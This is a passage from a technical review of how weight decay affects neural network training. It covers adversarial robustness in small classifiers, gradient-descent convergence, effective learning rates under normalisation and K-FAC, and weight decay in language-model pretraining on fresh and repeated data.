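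The new activation also helped on real images. Min and Vidal trained networks with ordinary starting weights to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, then attacked them by changing each pixel by no more than a set amount. Networks with larger p were more robust and slightly more accurate on unaltered images. Larger p also helped when the networks classified photographs using features extracted by an existing image network.

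The digit networks did not learn a separate unit for each digit, so the theory does not fully explain the improvement. Their hidden-layer activity did have a higher stable rank, which Min and Vidal suggest may be the reason. If they are right, weight decay could reduce robustness because it tends to lower the rank of weight matrices, but they did not test this.

### Starting weights that the data never correct

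Weight decay has a clearer benefit when the training inputs do not vary in every direction. The loss gradient for a unit's incoming weights is a sum of training inputs. If the inputs all lie in a low-dimensional subspace, the gradient does too, so without weight decay the components of the weights outside the subspace keep their random starting values. These components do not affect the network's output on the training examples, but an attacker can use them to change the output by moving an input outside the subspace.

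Consider a linear classifier with one useful input and 10,000 others that are always zero in training. Suppose that the useful weight has grown to 5 and the others still have their starting values of 0.1 in size, so that together they have length 10. A positive example with a useful input of 1 has a score of 5, and its distance from the boundary is

5 / √(5² + 10²) = 0.45.

With weight decay, the unused weights shrink to about 5% of their starting size by time 3/λ. If the loss keeps the useful weight near 5, the distance rises to 0.995, close to the maximum of 1. Starting with smaller weights would also help. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) studied two-layer ReLU networks on data in a low-dimensional subspace and found that these two remedies, a squared-norm penalty and smaller starting weights, make the networks more robust to perturbations outside that subspace.

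This is the mechanism that Krogh and Hertz described, but here it may leave test accuracy unchanged, because new inputs from the same source also lie in the subspace. Training for longer without decay would eventually have a similar effect, because the useful weight keeps growing. But the weight grows only logarithmically, and it would have to reach about 70 before the distance exceeded 0.99, which would take a training time of roughly 10³⁰.

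### How slowly the boundary reaches the best position

Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved that a ReLU network can have the same problem even when the max-margin solution is the most robust one possible. Their network has a single input, two hidden units and fixed outgoing weights:

f(x) = ReLU(w₁x + b₁) − ReLU(w₂x + b₂).

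The training set has two examples, a positive one at 1 and a negative one at −1. The most robust boundary is at 0, which gives an input margin of 1. Once the average exponential loss is below 0.5, gradient flow approaches a solution with this boundary. Gradient descent with a small constant learning rate does too, but for almost all starting weights, the gap between the input margin and 1 shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t after t steps.

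The delay comes from an imbalance in the starting weights. After a while, each unit is active for only one of the examples. From then on, each step changes w₁ and b₁ by the same amount, so their difference stays fixed. For the other unit, w₂ + b₂ stays fixed. The boundary lies at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the starting weights, half of w₁ − b₁ + w₂ + b₂, while the denominator grows like log t. The boundary therefore moves towards 0 only as fast as the weights grow.

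Smorodinsky and colleagues did not study weight decay, but a short calculation shows it would remove this imbalance. Decay multiplies w₁ − b₁ and w₂ + b₂ by e^(−λt), so the numerator shrinks exponentially instead of approaching a constant. The table shows this for gradient flow starting from w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.2 and zero biases. The best position is 0, and the input margin is 1 minus the value shown.

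| Training time | Boundary without decay | Boundary with λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 3,000 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The boundary starts in the best position because both biases are zero. Early training moves it away because the unit with the smaller weight changes faster. Without decay, the boundary is still 0.08 from the best position at time 1,000,000 (20 million steps at a learning rate of 0.05).

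Smorodinsky and colleagues also ran 10,000 trials with standard random starting weights and zero biases. About a quarter of the networks learned to classify both examples. In more than 10% of those successful networks, the numerator approaches at least 1, so coming within 0.01 of the best input margin requires a denominator of about 100. Because the denominator grows logarithmically, reaching that size would take more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

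They call the convergence "prohibitively slow", which is true of the last few per cent of the input margin. In the table, though, the input margin of the network without decay is never more than about a fifth below the best, and more than half of that gap has closed by the end. They argue that larger networks are unlikely to do better, because part of a larger network can have the same slow dynamics, but they did not test this.

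Weight decay helps in this network and in the subspace example because the fragility comes from starting weights that minimising the loss does not correct. It would not protect in the same way on the orthogonal examples of Vardi and colleagues, where the fragile solution has the smaller norm. Its effect on a real image network may depend on which case the network's data more closely resembles. The experiments of Vardi and colleagues and of Min and Vidal do not settle this, because they varied width, dataset size and activation function, not the strength of weight decay.

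## Weight decay as a change to the dynamics of training

In 2012 the developers of AlexNet reported that weight decay lowered the training error, although a penalty that restricts what a network can compute should make the training data harder to fit. Many later networks also contain normalisation layers, which cancel any change in the scale of the weights before them, so shrinking those weights does not limit what the network can compute. Observations like these led to a rival account, in which decay helps mainly by changing how far each training step moves the network.

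### Weights whose scale has no effect

Batch normalisation takes a unit's values over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Values of 2, 4 and 6 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Halving the unit's incoming weights changes the values to 1, 2 and 3, which again become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Decay therefore cannot simplify the function by shrinking these weights. The penalised loss has no minimum, because shrinking them further always reduces the penalty without changing the fit. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, concluded that a squared-norm penalty "has no regularizing effect when combined with normalization" and acts through the learning rate instead.

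Let w be the weights before a normalisation layer. The loss is the same at w and at w/2, so around w/2 the same rises and falls in the loss occur over half the distance, and the gradient is twice as large. A gradient step from w/2 is then twice as long and acts on a vector half as long, so it turns the vector about four times as far. Only the direction of w affects the network's output, which makes the effective learning rate

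η / ‖w‖².

With η = 0.1, a norm of 10 gives an effective rate of 0.001, and a norm of 5 gives 0.004. Adam's steps hardly depend on the size of the gradient, so its effective rate is η/‖w‖, and halving the norm only doubles that rate.

The norm settles where the gradient steps and the decay balance. Moving along w does not change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to w, and every gradient step makes w slightly longer. If the gradient has length G at norm 1, it has length G/‖w‖ in general. Each step then adds η²G²/‖w‖² to the squared norm, while decay removes about 2ηλ‖w‖². At the balance point, each step turns w by an angle of

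ηG / ‖w‖² = √(2ηλ).

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this angle is 0.01 radians. Without decay, the norm keeps growing and the angle shrinks. If w starts small, the angle at step t is 1/√(2t), which gives 0.01 at step 5,000 but only 0.0007 at step 1,000,000. This calculation treats G as constant and ignores momentum. Decay in such a layer therefore works like a learning-rate schedule, because it stops the effective rate from falling.

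### Copying the norm without the decay

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation on two image networks, VGG16 and ResNet32, in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who trained networks on random labels.) They tuned the learning rate and the decay for each optimiser. Under stochastic gradient descent, decay raised VGG16's test accuracy from 68.4% to 73.3% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and ResNet32's from 73.6% to 77.7%. Both networks used batch normalisation in every layer except the last.

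Applying decay to the normalised layers produced most of the gain, while applying it to the last layer alone made hardly any difference. If decay worked by limiting the function, it should have mattered most in the last layer, where the scale of the weights affects the scores.

In a second experiment, they trained ResNet32 without decay but rescaled each normalised layer after every epoch, so that its norm matched the norm from the run with decay. The rescaling changed the network's effective learning rate but not its predictions. It nearly closed the gap in test accuracy between the two runs, and adding decay to the last layer closed the rest. Without decay or rescaling, the effective learning rate of the first layer fell tenfold within 50 epochs.

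This is strong evidence that weight decay in normalised layers helps through the effective learning rate. It does not explain why a higher effective rate improves generalisation, and Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier findings that gradient noise acts as a regulariser to explain that. The argument also does not directly apply to networks without normalisation, where the weight norm affects the outputs. In Truong and colleagues' grokking experiments, for instance, the relative step size was unlikely to explain the norm's whole effect.

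### Decay under second-order optimisers

The other two mechanisms concern K-FAC, an optimiser that rescales the gradient by an estimate C of the curvature:

θ ← θ − ηC⁻¹∇L(θ) − ηλθ.

The decay term λθ equals C⁻¹(λCθ), and λCθ is the gradient of the penalty (λ/2)θᵀCθ if C is held constant. Because K-FAC multiplies the gradient by C⁻¹, plain weight decay under K-FAC penalises θᵀCθ instead of ‖θ‖². One version of K-FAC uses the Gauss-Newton matrix for C, which measures how strongly changes in the parameters affect the outputs. With this choice, θᵀCθ in a bias-free ReLU network of L layers is L² times the average squared length of the output vector, so the penalty discourages large outputs.

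For a linear network whose inputs are uncorrelated and have mean zero and equal variance, the average squared output is proportional to the squared norm of the input-output Jacobian. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and it measures how sensitive the network is to its input. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the result holds for real networks by measuring the squared Jacobian norm at the end of training.

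| Optimiser | VGG16 without decay | VGG16 with decay | ResNet32 without decay | ResNet32 with decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 564 | 142 | 2,765 | 1,074 |
| K-FAC | 498 | 51 | 2,115 | 64 |

Decay reduced the Jacobian norm under both optimisers, but much more under K-FAC. It also improved accuracy more under K-FAC. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation or data augmentation, decay raised test accuracy from 83.9% to 89.8% under K-FAC, and from 83.2% to 84.9% under stochastic gradient descent. Among networks that fitted all their training data, those with a smaller Jacobian norm also had a smaller gap between training and test loss. Zhang and colleagues therefore interpret decay under K-FAC as limiting the network's capacity, so even they do not attribute all of weight decay's effect to step size.

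In layers with batch normalisation, neither explanation applies to an ideal K-FAC, because the scale of the weights does not affect the Jacobian and the curvature estimate cancels the effect of the weight norm on the step. But practical versions of K-FAC add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature estimate to keep the steps from becoming too large.

Suppose the damping is 0.001 and the curvature is 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another. K-FAC multiplies the gradient by 1/1.001 in the first direction and 1/0.011 in the second, so it moves about 91 times as far in the flatter direction for the same gradient. If the weight norm grows a hundredfold, both curvatures fall by a factor of 10,000. The damping is then at least ten times as large as either curvature, the ratio drops to about 1.1, and K-FAC behaves much like ordinary gradient descent.

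Weight decay prevents this by keeping the norm small. Applying decay only to the normalised layers improved K-FAC's accuracy on CIFAR-100. The gain was largest for a version that estimates curvature differently, using the Fisher matrix. This matrix shrinks as predictions become confident, and its size fell by four orders of magnitude in 50 epochs, even after correcting for the weight norm. This evidence is less direct than the rescaling experiment because it does not separate the effect of damping from the other effects of decay.

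### Keeping the noise alive

D'Angelo and colleagues looked for an explanation that does not depend on normalisation. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with high or low learning rates. After 250 epochs, they lowered the learning rate to 0.001 in every run. Runs with the same weight decay then reached the same training loss and the same weight norm, and therefore the same penalised loss. However, the runs that started with a high learning rate had lower test error.

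Neither the final norm nor the penalised loss can explain that difference. The norm may still matter, however, because decay had already brought these runs to a common norm before they were compared. D'Angelo and colleagues argue that decay makes the benefit of a high learning rate possible by sustaining the noise in stochastic gradient descent.

In a two-class classifier, each example's gradient is proportional to the error in its predicted probability. The error is 0.1 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 0.001 if it gives 0.999. Without weight decay, these errors shrink as the weights grow, which also shrinks the differences between batches that cause gradient noise. With decay and a high learning rate, the weight norm stops growing and the training loss levels off above zero, so the noise continues.

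They conjecture that, on average, noisy training behaves as if it were minimising

L_λ(θ) + ησ²‖J(θ)‖²,

where σ is the typical size of the errors and J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters (not the inputs, as in the Jacobian above). Intuitively, a random step disturbs the outputs more where J is large. This raises the average loss there, and training tends to drift towards regions where J is smaller.

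The table gives test errors for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. D'Angelo and colleagues measured them on a running average of the weights to filter out the noise.

| Weight decay λ | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 25% | 17% | 13% |
| 0.001 | 33% | 21% | 13% | 11% |
| 0.005 | 34% | 16% | 10% | 9% |
| 0.01 | 34% | 11% | 10% | 13% |

Weight decay did not help at the lowest learning rate, but it reduced the error at higher ones, except when the learning rate and weight decay were both at their maximum. On Tiny-ImageNet, combinations of learning rate η and weight decay λ with the same product ηλ gave similar errors, and the error was lowest at an intermediate product. This pattern is consistent with both the noise account and the effective learning rate account, because ηλ also sets the angle through which the weights of normalised layers rotate at each step.

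The column for a learning rate of 0.001 is weaker evidence than it seems. Even with λ = 0.01, a weight without a loss gradient would need 100,000 steps to shrink to 37% of its size. A run of 100 epochs takes only about 39,000 steps at a typical batch size of 128, so decay had little time to shrink the weights.

A cleaner test used networks altered so that rescaling the weights did not change the output. The researchers reset the weight norm to 1 after every step, so decay was not needed to control it. Even with the norm fixed, the test error depended strongly on the learning rate and was lowest at an intermediate value.

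The role of the Jacobian is less certain. In the running averages, higher learning rates led to smaller Jacobian norms, as the conjecture predicts. But when D'Angelo and colleagues lowered the learning rate at the end of training instead of averaging, higher learning rates led to larger norms. They suggest that lowering the rate changes the implicit penalty, but this explanation also makes the conjecture harder to test. The Jacobian norm also kept falling as ηλ rose past its best value, although the test error got worse, so a smaller norm is not always better.

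In their abstract, they claim that weight decay is never useful as an explicit regulariser, but in their conclusion they say only that it is "seldom valuable" in that role. The weaker claim fits the evidence better. The ResNet experiments show that the penalised loss alone does not determine generalisation, but the penalty may still contribute to it.

### Language models that see their data once

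D'Angelo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on fresh text for 50,000 steps, using about 3.3 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The gap between training and validation loss was close to zero with or without decay, but decay of 0.1 or 0.3 lowered the final training loss. These runs reproduced a result from Chinchilla's developers, who found that decay lowered the final training loss by about 0.02 and that the advantage appeared only after roughly 80% of the run.

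The delay is what one would expect from a higher effective learning rate. For a linear model trained on squared error, the excess error after t steps is at most about

(1 − ημ)^t · D² + ησ²,

where D is the starting distance from the best weights, μ is the smallest curvature of the loss and σ² is now the variance of the gradient noise. A higher rate shrinks the first term faster but increases the second. Suppose that D = 1, μ = 0.01 and σ² = 4.

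| Learning rate | Bound after 5,000 steps | Bound after then cutting the rate tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

The last column changes only the noise term and leaves out any further progress. The higher rate looks worse until the end of training, when the rate falls and most of the noise disappears. Likewise, a language model trained with weight decay can have a higher loss than one trained without it for most of training and still finish with a lower loss.

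D'Angelo and colleagues trained GPT-2 without weight decay, but adjusted the learning rate at each step so that η/‖θ‖ matched a run with decay. The whole loss curve then matched as well. For this model, a suitable learning-rate schedule could therefore provide all of decay's benefit to the training loss. But the schedule was unusual, and they obtained it from the run with decay, so decay may still be easier in practice.

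The match also required 32-bit arithmetic. The runs without decay diverged midway in bfloat16, a 16-bit format commonly used to save time and memory. This format stores only seven binary digits of the fraction, so it rounds numbers just above 1 to the nearest 0.008 and numbers just below 100 to the nearest 0.5. Larger weights and scores bring larger rounding errors, which may be why keeping the weights small helps.

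Training also diverged at an ordinary learning rate of 0.001 when the model processed 1,024 tokens at a time instead of 256. Without weight decay, all three runs in bfloat16 diverged late in training and did not recover, while training in 32-bit arithmetic stayed stable. Lowering the learning rate to 0.0006 prevented the divergence but gave a worse final loss than keeping it at 0.001 and adding weight decay. Here a smaller weight norm seems to help because of limited numerical precision, not because it makes the learned function simpler.

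These experiments support the dynamic account for training on fresh text, at least at this scale. D'Angelo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not run truly large experiments.

### Language models that repeat their data

The computation available for training is growing faster than the supply of text, so developers may increasingly have to repeat their data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied this situation using only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on computation. They began with AdamW and the usual weight decay of 0.1, and tuned the learning rate and the number of passes over the data for each model size. Because of overfitting, too many passes raised the validation loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

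They then tuned the decay as well. The best settings used far more decay than usual, especially for large models.

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Learning rate | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |

With these settings, larger models were always better. The validation loss closely followed the curve 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. For 1.4 billion parameters the curve gives about 3.47, compared with a best loss of 3.75 for the standard recipe, which fixes decay at 0.1. This difference of 0.28 means the model assigns the correct next token a probability about 32% higher, as a geometric average. The standard recipe would have needed about 2.1 times as much text to match the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

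Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found a similar benefit with 100 million tokens. They also trained diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked tokens rather than predict the next one. The table gives validation losses. Strong decay means a weight decay of 0.8 for the smallest model and 1.6 for the other two.

| Training | 140 million parameters | 257 million | 664 million |
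|---|---|---|---|
| Next token, decay 0.1 | 3.95 | 3.88 | 3.82 |
| Next token, strong decay, other settings retuned | 3.47 | 3.42 | 3.37 |
| Diffusion, decay 0.1 | 3.65 | 3.60 | 3.68 |
| Diffusion, strong decay, nothing else changed | 3.58 | 3.48 | 3.39 |

Weight decay does not explain all of the improvement in next-token models, because Xu and colleagues also changed the learning rate. They fixed it at 0.0002 in the runs with weak decay, but used rates 5 to 15 times as high in the runs with strong decay. The diffusion models give a cleaner comparison, because only the decay changed. Stronger decay lowered the loss by 0.07, 0.12 and 0.29, from the smallest model to the largest, even though every model also used dropout. Xu and colleagues reported the lowest validation loss of any epoch for each diffusion model, so stopping the weakly decayed runs at their best epoch would not have achieved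 the same result.

Earlier researchers had compared diffusion and next-token models with a decay of 0.1 and concluded that diffusion models make better use of repeated text. With strong decay, that advantage largely disappeared, although the two losses are not exactly comparable because the diffusion loss is only an upper bound. When Xu and colleagues added random masking to next-token training with strong decay, the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model still fell slightly, from 3.35 to 3.32.

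### Regularisation or a better schedule

These gains are hard to reconcile with the claim that weight decay never regularises, if regularisation simply means reducing overfitting. But D'Angelo and colleagues accept that decay reduces overfitting on repeated data. Their claim is that it does so through noise and step size, not by penalising the norm. The best decay for different amounts of text might seem to settle the matter. Xu and colleagues selected these values:

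| Parameters | 100 million tokens | 200 million | 300 million | 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 257 million | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The best decay was higher for larger models and lower with more data. Each doubling of the data, from 100 to 200 to 400 million tokens, halved the best decay in all three rows. Krogh and Hertz's linear theory predicts this halving. Their best decay, σ²/u², applies to a loss summed over the examples. Language models are trained on the average loss, for which the best decay with n examples is σ²/(nu²), which halves when n doubles.

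The dynamic account can also predict this pattern, so the pattern is not enough to choose between the two accounts. AdamW's weights are a running sum of past updates, and decay reduces the contribution of each update to 37% after 1/(ηλ) steps. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 million tokens, with η = 0.001 and λ = 3.2, that takes about 310 steps, or 0.8 passes over the data. With 200 million tokens, one pass takes twice as many steps and the best decay is half as strong, so the figure is again 0.8 passes, as it is with 400 million. Perhaps training works best when the weights average the updates from about one pass, whatever their norm. Xu and colleagues tried only decay values that differed by factors of two, so the match is less exact than it looks.

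Some of Kim and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of the dynamic account, in which decay only raises the effective learning rate by a constant factor. If that were true, tuning the learning rate should have given the same benefit. They tuned it in the standard recipe, and the best loss was still 3.75. A suitable learning rate schedule might do better, as it did for GPT-2 on fresh text.

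They also found that when they averaged the predictions of several separately trained models, the best results came from training each model with about half as much decay and twice as many passes over the data as was best for a model used alone. Averaging cancels errors that differ between models, so overfitting in each model does less harm. This suggests that strong decay mainly suppresses these errors, but it does not show whether a smaller norm or the changed course of training is responsible.

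D'Angelo and colleagues ran an experiment on fresh text that could separate these explanations if it were repeated on reused text. A model would be trained without decay while copying the effective learning rate of a run with strong decay. If the validation losses matched, the change in training dynamics would be enough to explain the benefit of strong decay. If they did not, the limit that AdamW places on individual weights would be a plausible reason for the difference. Raising λ from 0.1 to 3.2 lowers this limit from 10 to about 0.31, which many more weights could reach.

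### After pretraining

The validation loss at the end of pretraining may not be the right measure for choosing the decay, because developers usually train a language model further before releasing it. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* found that pretraining with a decay strength that does not give the lowest pretraining loss can still lead to a better model after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task).

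Kim and colleagues also continued training Llama 3.2, a public model with 3 billion parameters, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Repeating the data raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 34.5% to 35.8%, but weight decay during this later training did not help. Overfitting may have been a smaller problem because the model had already learned from a vast amount of other text and the dataset was 20 times the size of the one in their main experiments. The strong decay that worked for small datasets is therefore not a general recommendation for language models.
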